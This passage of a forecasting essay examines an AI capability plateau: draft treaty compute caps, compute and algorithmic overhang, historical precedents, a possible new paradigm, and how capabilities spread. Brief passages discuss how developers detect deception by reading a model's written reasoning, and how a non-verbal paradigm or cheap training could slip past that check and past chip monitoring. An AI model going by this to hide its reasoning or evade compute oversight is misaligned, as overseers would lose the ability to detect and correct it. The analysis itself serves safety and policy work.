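*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the same team, supplies the missing detail on enforcement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.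 The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Both plans need political will that doesn't exist, as their authors admit. Plan A assumes that several more scares like Mythos persuade the American government that it has lost control. During a stall, new models would cause no such scares, so governments could lose their motive for an agreement just when it would require them to give up only progress they weren't making anyway. The off switch is the part most likely to attract support in those years. Governments could build it without accepting anyone's forecast, and they could use the same inspectors and chip records against terrorists or a rival's secret weapons programme.

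## Whether unused computing power would make progress resume suddenly

Every plan for making good use of a plateau assumes that people will have time to react when it ends. But if chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while AI capabilities stand still, developers could train far larger models as soon as the obstacle to progress disappears, and might make up several years of missed progress within months. Resources that accumulate this way are usually called an overhang.

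A sudden restart would be dangerous because people learn to control a new technology largely by trial and error. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, testers can catch a dangerous ability while it is still weak, and researchers can see which methods are beginning to fail. If a model skips three generations, its developers may discover a dangerous ability only when it can already do serious harm. Governments and auditors would also have to respond to several years of changes at once.

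### What piles up

Zach Stein-Perlman defines the term in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). There is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them, especially by using more compute for training. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which gives

overhang = log₁₀ (largest training run possible now / largest training run so far)

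If the largest run so far took 10²⁷ operations and a developer could start one of 10²⁹ tomorrow, the overhang is 2.

Computing power could help progress resume suddenly even if it was in use during the plateau, because a developer with a promising new method could outbid the customers using it. Most chips would probably be serving customers, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together held only about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer would have plenty to bid for.

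Better algorithms can accumulate too. If a cap on the size of training runs ended, researchers could apply several years of ideas developed on small models to large ones at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so developers need about a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates.

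Leicht adds another kind of overhang, which comes from adoption rather than training. ChatGPT's early flaws did little damage because hardly anybody depended on it. An outage was a nuisance, and ChatGPT couldn't leak much private data because few people had given it any. If companies spend a plateau connecting AI to their records, payments and customer service, they can deploy the next generation in all of those systems almost immediately, before anyone has found its early faults. This overhang grows with every year of use, regardless of what caused the plateau or whether anyone builds more chips.

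Whether unused computing power would make progress resume suddenly depends heavily on what caused the plateau. After an enforced halt, the old methods still work, so more compute should produce a stronger model straight away. In a technical plateau, developers have already found that larger training runs aren't worth their cost, so extra chips won't help much until somebody has an idea that can use them. Some new ideas might need little compute at all. If a shortage of chips or electricity caused the plateau, computing power would already be scarce, so a surplus would be unlikely to build up.

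### Five years of chips

Current growth rates reported by Epoch AI give a rough idea of how large the jump could be. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020.

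Suppose AI capabilities stall for five years and the chip industry carries on as before. The stock of compute then grows by

2.6⁵ ≈ 119

If the largest training run uses the same share of that stock as it does today, the first run after the stall can be 119 times as large as the last one before it, an overhang of about 2.1 orders of magnitude.

A developer that returns with only its old budget can do much less. The same money, adjusted for inflation, buys

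1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3

times as much compute, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 per cent for the yearly improvement, which makes the five-year figure anything from about 5 to 13.

The larger jump is available on the first day only because the chips are already running somewhere. Building a new data centre on the largest scale would take about two years. Chips in scattered data centres are also harder to use for a single run than chips in one building, so even 119 is probably more than a developer could use at once.

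At the recent growth rate, training compute would have risen 3,125-fold in those five years. A 119-fold jump would make up three years of that growth, and a 7.3-fold jump a little over one. But the recent rate couldn't have lasted five more years. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, perhaps 3 per cent of all the AI compute sold so far. If a leading run now uses roughly that much, a run five years later on the old trend would need more than three quarters of the world's AI chips at that time. Even without a stall, growth in training compute would eventually have had to slow to about the growth rate of the chip stock. A developer coming out of the stall might therefore have nearly as much compute as it would have had without one.

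Better algorithms could make the jump much larger. A threefold gain each year compounds to a 243-fold gain over five years, and multiplying this by 119 gives an effective increase of about 29,000-fold. This is an extreme upper limit, because researchers discover many improvements by training large models, and some improvements work only at large scale. Slower algorithmic progress would also probably be part of the cause of a technical plateau.

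Leicht illustrated the danger by imagining that developers had first built today's language models when compute was 100 times more cost-efficient. At 49 per cent a year, a hundredfold improvement takes between eleven and twelve years, so his example fits either a long plateau or a shorter one in which spending on chips also grows.

### If the money leaves

A stall could easily damage the chip industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies in that position need savings or outside funding to keep building, and investors would be less willing to provide that funding if the models had stopped improving.

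The table repeats the calculation with lower spending. If the stock of compute grew 2.6 times in the last year, that year's purchases make up about 62 per cent of it. Each row adds five more years of purchases to the present stock. The third column assumes that every chip wears out or becomes too costly to run after five years. The last column uses the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

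| During the stall | World's AI compute after five years (today = 1) | If chips last five years | Years of recent training growth made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at today's rate | 119 | 118 | 3.0 |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| Spending falls by 90% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Spending falls by 90% and chips stop improving | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The size of the overhang depends far more on whether people keep buying chips than on whether the chips improve. If spending collapses and old chips wear out, the world could end the stall with less AI compute than it had at the start.

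The top row is probably too high even without a crash. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There is also some weak evidence of further slowing. But the bottom rows may be too low for a single buyer, because after a crash many existing chips would be mostly idle, and a rich company or government could rent a much larger share of them than any developer can get today.

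### Catching up or carrying on

Having more compute after a pause won't necessarily put a developer where it would have been without the pause. Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, AI progress follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back to it as soon as they can. In the other, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a five-year pause leaves them permanently five years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

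If progress stalls for *D* years and developers then quickly make up a fraction *f* of the lost ground, they remain (1 − *f*) × *D* years behind the earlier trend. For example, if the stall lasts five years and *f* is 0.6, they suddenly make three years' worth of progress and remain two years behind. The overhang worry is about that sudden advance, and the remaining two years are ordinary delay.

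Stein-Perlman suggests some ways to think about *f*. One is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been much weaker, what developers lacked in 2018 was knowledge, and a stall that stops people from gaining knowledge would leave most of the gap in place. Another is to ask what would go wrong if a developer today tried a training run of 10²⁸ operations, far larger than any it had attempted. Developers learn from each run how to carry out the next one, so a large run goes better for a developer that did one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

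AI progress also drives further progress. Better models earn money for larger training runs, attract investors and talented researchers, help with research, and produce data on how people use them. Progress can also slow itself, for example if a frightening new ability turns the public against AI, but Stein-Perlman thinks the overall effect is to speed it up. Because a stall would weaken this effect, he considers a full catch-up even less realistic than it first seems.

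These feedback effects are larger now than when he wrote. If AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, a stalled industry would lose the extra speed from each new model. But it would keep its existing models, and those of late 2026 can do much of the engineering needed to prepare a larger training run. A stall that began today would therefore probably be shorter than one that began in 2023.

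How a stall ends matters as much as the size of the overhang. A permanent ban that nobody can evade makes the overhang irrelevant, because nobody ever uses it. A ceiling on training compute might vanish suddenly if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a rival's breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman would prefer a ceiling that rises gradually, like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, or safety audits of each large training run. Governments could not use either method to control how a technical plateau ends.

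### Looking for a precedent

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched the history of other technologies for the same pattern, in which steady growth pauses because of an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then rapidly returns to the old trend because an important input improved in the meantime. He used 21 case studies of unusually fast progress and a database with 135 entries on how costs and production change over time, several hundred graphs in all.

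He answered that he had found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set a new record in 1947, but the next large gains came only in 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Jet engines had matured in aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could hardly get one until airliners began to use them in the late 1950s. Over the next two years, the record rose extremely fast and nearly reached its pre-war trend, then stalled again.

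Heninger warns against drawing strong conclusions from this case, because few people spend much money on the land speed record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and the record would have risen more smoothly. Many people are willing to spend money on AI, so under a ban somebody might secretly begin using the extra chips before the ban ended.

Readers later proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the United States entered the Second World War, it built many aircraft carriers, and by one set of figures the tonnage of its navy grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger examined the figures and saw an apparent catch-up for the American navy, perhaps for the Italian one, and for none of the other great powers.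 But he concluded that the figures are unreliable, since they mix warships with supply vessels and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The war would probably have led the United States to build these ships even without the treaty.

Heninger did find two technologies whose progress paused and then sped up for internal reasons. The capacity of optical cables stopped growing because the next design needed three separate changes to work together. When engineers managed all three, capacity quickly returned to the old trend. Particle accelerators went through similar cycles as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Heninger sets both cases aside because he is asking what a government ban would do, and neither pause was imposed from outside. They are his most relevant cases for a technical plateau, because they show that a field can hit a barrier and then catch up quickly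 to its old trend, though the speed came from new designs rather than a stockpile of materials.

### What the missing precedent proves

The lack of a clear example in several hundred graphs is only weak evidence against an overhang, because most of those graphs couldn't have shown one. A technology can show an overhang only if something external stops its progress while its main input keeps improving, and that obstacle then disappears completely. Very few technologies meet these conditions. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, but could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. That leaves perhaps three cases, of which two have unusable data and one partly fits the overhang argument's prediction. Even three clear failures to catch up rapidly would be limited evidence, because they would occur one time in eight if half of all such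 pauses ended in rapid catch-up.

His explanations for the shortage of examples are more informative than the count. One is that governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974 American biologists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines. The rules have loosened since but remain tighter than before the ban. Another is that a ban destroys excitement about a technology, so investors move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. Investment can return quickly, but rebuilding a trained workforce takes longer.

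He also points out that an input may stop improving if it loses its main customer. Almost none of the world's jet engines are sold for use in racing cars, so a pause in racing had no effect on engine design. AI is a much more important source of demand for chips, and some kinds of chip are used only for AI.

AI chips bring in about a third of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If AI demand disappeared, TSMC would still have the customers who provide the other two thirds, and they would want better chips too. AI demand would not disappear as long as companies kept using existing models. A plateau would therefore slow the improvement of chips without stopping it. But TSMC's other customers would not keep the stock of AI chips growing, because companies that make phones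 have no reason to fill data centres with them, and the large numbers in the calculation come from that stock.

The combined evidence supports Heninger's conclusion that a complete catch-up is unlikely after a long ban. The evidence against a partial catch-up after a short ban is weaker, because most of the capital, staff and data centres would still be in place. Heninger thinks overhang is plausible enough to worry about, but expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate if a ban ends.

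### Harmful, less helpful or harmless

A stall's main effect is to delay dangerous AI, and an overhang of unused computing power is a side effect that offsets some of the benefit. The overhang could outweigh the benefit, but people who oppose a pause sometimes conclude that it would make things worse just because there would be an overhang. That conclusion also requires evidence that the overhang would do more harm than the delay does good.

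Suppose that without a stall, AI would take *L* years to cross the last stretch before the dangerous level, when researchers have the most realistic systems to study. After a stall of *D* years, developers cross the same stretch in *R* years. Researchers have gained *D* years with weaker models and lost *L* − *R* years with stronger ones. If a year on the last stretch is worth *v* years of the stall, the stall has reduced the useful time for safety only if

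*v* × (*L* − *R*) > *D*

If a five-year stall shortens the last stretch from two years to six months, researchers lose a year and a half of late time. The stall then does harm only if a late year is worth more than 3.3 stall years. If a late year is worth two stall years (*v* = 2), the overhang takes away the equivalent of three stall years, leaving a net gain of two. If developers resume at the old rate, the last stretch keeps its original length (*R* = *L*) and the overhang makes no difference. It also makes no difference if the stall never ends. The numbers in this example are invented, and the inequality leaves out the other risks that accumulate during a stall.

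Researchers can't lose more than the *L* years they would have had. Anyone who expects the last stretch to take only a few months has little to fear from an overhang, since it could shorten that stretch by a few months at most. Someone who expects it to take ten years has more to lose, but would need to explain how more chips alone could let developers finish it in a few months.

*R* is also unlikely to be close to zero. Training a large model takes months, engineers have to solve problems that appear only at the new scale, and some steps can't start until others finish. A stall also reduces spending on nearly everything that AI progress needs, including chip factories, research staff and data centres. If only one of these fell behind, progress might jump once it caught up, but when several fall behind together, developers run into one shortage after another. This reasoning is strongest for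 a ban on all AI research. If a ban covered only the largest training runs, companies would keep selling existing models, buying chips and looking for better algorithms, and *R* would be smaller.

People mainly disagree about the value of *v*. Stein-Perlman, like Bostrom, thinks time is worth more near the end, which implies a high *v* for a stall that begins far below the dangerous level. Gan's basic scenario implies a fairly low *v* for a stall that begins soon after AI has automated software engineering, and only an extremely fast restart would make such a stall harmful.

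Some people go further and conclude that developers should advance as fast as they can. They argue that if the smartest AI always needs a large part of the world's computing power, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of copies of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject this argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They point out that Sam Altman used it in 2023 to justify OpenAI's speed, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That casts doubt on his sincerity, but the argument could still be sound.

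Their better objection is that racing doesn't remove the overhang. Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. A comment on Stein-Perlman's analysis gives rough figures for GPT-4, which needed about 10,000 chips for training and can probably run on eight, so its training chips could run about 1,250 copies. According to the comment, a model three times larger takes nine times the compute to train but only three times the compute to run. By that rule, a training run 119 times the size of GPT-4's would produce a model about eleven times larger, and its chips could run about 13,600 copies.

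AI agents could reach such numbers even without a stall. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. A stall would add to that number, but a developer that built a dangerous system next year without a stall could also run an enormous number of copies.

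Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that small steps in compute mean small steps in danger. They note that intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, yet other animals had no time to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might invent algorithms that soon let thousands of faster AIs run on the same hardware. They present this as a likely possibility but don't estimate when it would happen. If they are right, *L* is short with or without a stall, and rushing mainly uses up years in which people could work on alignment. They believe much of this work has to be done in sequence, so adding researchers or models can't make up for the lost years.

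Developers also have some control over how fast they advance after a stall. A company with 119 times its old compute could use a fifth of the increase at a time and test the result at each step. It is less likely to do this if rivals are close behind. A ceiling on training compute tends to narrow the gap, because rivals can keep advancing until they reach the ceiling while the leader has to wait. When the ceiling is lifted, several companies may start from the same level with the same number of unused chips, and one that paused to run tests would fall behind.

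## Resumption through a new kind of AI

Spare chips can't end a technical plateau until somebody has an idea for using them. The idea might get language models improving again, or it might be a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI. The field has changed paradigms before. For decades, many leading programs followed rules that people wrote, whereas today's leading programs learn from data.

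A new kind of AI could end a plateau with little warning because a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. Suppose language models have stopped improving, and a rival approach scores a hundredth as high on some measure but doubles its score every three months. It will overtake them in about 20 months. Six months before that, its score is still a quarter of theirs, and few people outside the field will have heard of it. Anyone who tracks only the best available systems will see no progress until the rival passes the language models.

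### An undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, describes this possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes language models will never manage certain things without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. People can do this, so he reasons that some algorithm can too. He attributes this ability mostly to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He also notes that the instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome and that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

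Byrnes guesses that after such a discovery, an AI of this kind could learn from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Once the approach did anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects this to take at most two calendar years, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run goes all the way to superintelligence.

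He also suspects that building larger models and looking for new algorithms compete for effort. If so, a stall in scaling, or a ban on it, would lead more people to look for new algorithms and could bring dangerous AI sooner. He isn't very confident about this. A stall would also deprive those researchers of help from better models and perhaps of some funding.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), Byrnes conceded that language models had probably become more capable than he would have guessed, but he still expected them to struggle with tasks far from anything people had written about. Nine months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's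 remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The proof makes it harder to believe that language models can't cope with novelty, though *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the model for months.

Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Byrnes used it to answer people who say that if a simple core of intelligence existed, somebody would have found it by now. He pointed out that nobody had proved the hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. His point still holds, since the hypothesis went unproved for 167 years even though a proof was possible. But he also suggested that the solution to a hard problem may be short and elegant, and this proof is about 250,000 pages long.

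### Whether it would come all at once

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects a slower change even if language models aren't the final approach. He argues that somebody will first build a weak, inefficient version of the new AI, and will probably combine it with language models and run it in a large data centre. He expects a much bigger cluster to produce a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thinks the whole transition would take six months to a few years, with some chance of it taking a decade.

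Byrnes answered that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would pay it much attention. He and Greenblatt mainly disagree about whether part of the new algorithm would be useful without the rest. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, may be one missing piece. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects its absence to be a bottleneck for years, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the problem may be easier than it looks. If developers can add continual learning to language models, Greenblatt's gradual path becomes more likely.

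A common objection to Byrnes is that algorithms improve through many small steps, so no single discovery should matter so much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without individual inventions and comparing how much compute each version needed. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the many small inventions they tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold. Two changes made up 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the Transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training data.

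This supports Byrnes's view. In another piece, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that, apart from the Transformer, core learning algorithms have become perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. He takes this as modest evidence that researchers get close to an approach's limit soon after finding it. A new approach might then go from promising to powerful without a long period of tinkering.

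The experiments also count against the idea that somebody will find the new approach on one graphics card. The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. A researcher with a small machine would have seen a much smaller improvement. If the next paradigm's advantage also grows with scale, its full power will first appear in large data centres, where more people are watching. Byrnes expects it to behave differently, because a brain needs so little computing power.

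Some of Byrnes's readers suggest that an unknown algorithm might be easier to control than a language model. He replies that he has a particular kind of algorithm in mind, which relies far more on reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and repeats whatever earns a reward. Language models pick up ordinary human behaviour by imitating text, and a system that learned mainly from reward would lack that starting point. Human brains seem to work this way without making everyone ruthless, so Byrnes studies how they do it. Greenblatt, however, doubts that the next paradigm will resemble a brain, and nobody can say much about how controllable the alternatives would be.

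### Two stalls that ended

Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting connections between many simple units, were popular in the late 1980s. Most AI researchers had lost interest by the late 1990s, and the approach stayed out of fashion for roughly fifteen years. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, and the winning error rate fell from about 26 per cent to about 16. By 2015 it was below 4 per cent. The basic idea was old, but by 2012 researchers had over a million labelled photographs, graphics chips fast enough to train on them, and some better training techniques.

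AlexNet looks less abrupt when measured against earlier progress than it does in the usual account. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that it did not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Judging by the contest's error rates, it delivered about four years of progress in one, although the earlier trend is based on only two years of results. A minority of researchers had continued to believe in neural networks throughout. In 2011 one of their programs had beaten people at recognising traffic signs, so a well-informed observer had about a year's notice. Most specialists in computer vision were using other methods and were surprised.

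The second stall concerned pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up this stage had levelled off, and leaks from several companies supported this. Prominent sceptics concluded that the technology was hitting a wall. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* disagreed at the time, because OpenAI's o1 had already shown that a model could improve by reasoning for longer before it answered.

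OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the Reuters interview, so most people heard of the wall only after the way past it was public. Even counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the stall lasted only eighteen months, and models improved somewhat during it. Capability then rose very quickly, as METR's figures show. Researchers at OpenAI obviously knew what was coming, and some competitors knew at least in outline, since Amodei was predicting that later stages of training would soon need more compute than pre-training.

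In both cases, the new approach existed before the stall ended, and someone who looked beyond the leading systems could have seen it. But o1 was still a language model, so it was a much smaller change than the one Byrnes expects. And in 2012, only one approach to AI had stalled, while others kept improving.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts collected its cases to find out how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its trend. It measured each leap in years of progress at the previous pace. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a leap of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive. Of 38 trends, 12 (32 per cent) contained at least one clear leap of a century or more. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so the share for technology in general should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which discusses the study, gives 42 per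 cent for a different selection and also warns that the true rate is lower.

These figures also cover long histories, in which each trend had on average one clear leap of that size per thousand years, or about a 2 per cent chance in any twenty-year period. Chess program ratings had no leap equal to even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

Superconductivity is the closest case to a plateau that ends with a new paradigm. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct did not rise between 1973 and 1986, when physicists tried a new family of ceramics. AI Impacts estimates that the first of these ceramics raised the record by as much as 26 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, and that another, a year later, raised it by 140 years' worth. After that, the record rose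 about fourteen times as fast as before.

A low base rate is only partly reassuring about AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* deals separately with cases where a measure goes from zero to something, which it considers more common than leaps in an existing trend. If a new kind of AI did something that no earlier system could do at all, there would be no existing trend to depart from.

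Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how long the wait for a new paradigm might be. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the present approach has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the use of large neural networks, it gives even odds within sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within five. If only an advance as important as the Transformer could end a plateau, the plateau would have a 53 per cent chance of ending within ten years and an 85 per cent chance within fifty. The rule uses no information specific to AI, and its results depend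 on which past advances one counts, but it is still hard to reconcile with confidence that a plateau would last a century.

### Preparations that would carry over

A new paradigm can change the risks. Leicht points out that the move to deep learning created a new problem, because nobody could read a network's decisions as they could a simple program's. It also made an older worry less pressing, since these systems don't seem to pursue a single goal as mechanically as early theorists had feared.

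Methods for training good behaviour are probably the most closely tied to present systems. Developers start with a model that already imitates people and reward it for the better parts of what it has learned. This would work less well on an AI that learned mostly from reward. Developers also check for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. CFG welcomed the chance to do this when o1 appeared, but the next kind of AI might not reason in words.

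Some interpretability research would carry over to a new kind of AI. A map of what each component does in one model would be of little use for a different design. More general techniques, such as training a small program to detect signs of a particular idea in a network's internal activity, could work on any neural network, but perhaps not on an AI that isn't one.

Evaluations should work better on a new kind of AI, because a test of whether an AI can break into a server doesn't depend on how the AI works inside. But the results may not stay valid. Byrnes warns that an AI that keeps learning could fail a test and later work out how to do the task, so testers would have to keep repeating the test after release.

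How well chip monitoring works depends on how much compute the new AI needs. Even o1 complicated rules based on compute. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that need most scrutiny, and CFG asked whether that still made sense when models could improve by using more compute after training. If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, tens of thousands of groups could train the new AI, and monitoring under the MIRI team's draft treaty, which begins above 16 specialised chips, would miss nearly all of them. If Greenblatt is right, the first versions will need a large cluster, and inspectors would have a year or more to notice one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds a reason to keep limits on compute. If the best algorithms show their advantage only at scale, restricting algorithm research without limiting compute probably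 won't stop them.

Good computer security is useful against any kind of AI, especially in hospitals and power grids. AI companies, however, might have to protect something different. A thief who wants a language model has to copy an enormous file, but Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of how to build one. If a new kind of AI were cheap to build, a thief might need only a guide like that.

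Incident-reporting rules don't depend on the AI's design either, but they help only if less serious incidents are reported before the worst one. Byrnes expects the new AI to reach superintelligence while its developers are still experimenting, before any customer has used it. To help in that case, the rules would have to cover experiments as well as products, including experiments at laboratories too small for today's laws to cover.

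For these reasons Byrnes wants safety researchers to study the next paradigm while it still looks irrelevant. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* similarly argues that the field has focused too much on language models. A plateau would be a good time to correct this, if someone funded work on systems that didn't yet do anything impressive.

### A research workforce that stands still

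How quickly researchers find a new paradigm also depends on how much existing AI can help them. Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to defend Byrnes's view that language models, like search engines and programming tools, help people do research but don't do it for them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent did all the programming, so participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1 was 0.07 times as efficient. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

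Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. 72 per cent of their solutions combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing one and 8 per cent modified one. So the result doesn't show that people are better at inventing. It may only show that neither people nor models invent much in 40 hours of computing.

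Unlike these problems, the search for a new paradigm also has no score that researchers can use to measure their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals based on the literature of 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete methods. This comparison is an imperfect test of originality, because a proposal for a new paradigm would also differ from most of the next year's papers.

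A rough calculation shows how much such a workforce might shorten a stall. Suppose people alone would need nine years to find the next paradigm and would spend half of that time designing and interpreting experiments. AI that does this half 2.3 times as fast would cut the total to about six and a half years. Even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to four and a half, unless it also helped people come up with the idea. The speedup would also stop doubling during a plateau. But the low cost matters as much as the speed, since a laboratory could run about thirty AI attempts for the price of one human attempt and pursue ideas that nobody would spend a career on. An expert with an unusual idea might make a lot of progress with that kind of help, as Alpöge did.

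The same systems could work on safety during the plateau, but they may be less good at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Today's models are strongest when they have a clear score to guide them, which safety research seldom provides. Unless people deliberately direct these systems towards safety, they may do more to end the plateau than to prepare anyone for what follows.

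## How a fixed level of capability spreads

If the best AI models stopped improving today, models that good would still get cheaper, developers who publish their models would catch up with those who don't, and users would learn to get more out of the same systems. So a criminal or terrorist group might have much stronger AI five years into a plateau than at the start.

### Who gets a capability, and when

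Pilz, Heim and Brown model this spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025). They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. Efficiency rises when chips do more per dollar and when better algorithms need fewer operations. For example, the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

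Greater efficiency lets more people afford a given capability (the access effect) and lets everyone train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose a few large companies are the first to build a model with some dangerous ability. As efficiency rises, medium-sized companies can build one too, and eventually so can individuals. By then the large companies have moved on to more advanced abilities, so they usually see each new danger before anyone else.

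Pilz and colleagues also consider a performance ceiling, where extra compute barely makes a model more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits reached such a ceiling in the early 2000s, at over 99 per cent accuracy. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so the leaders' advantage over smaller developers slowly shrinks.

If AI capabilities plateaued, access to the most capable models would spread until attackers and defenders had equally good systems. At present, defenders can use the leading companies' newest models to see what attackers will have later. They would need this preview less in a plateau, because no stronger models would be on the way. But testers don't find everything a model can do, and Pilz and colleagues expect some dangerous abilities to be discovered only after a model is widely available. Once access had spread, defenders would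 have no head start over attackers in finding these abilities.

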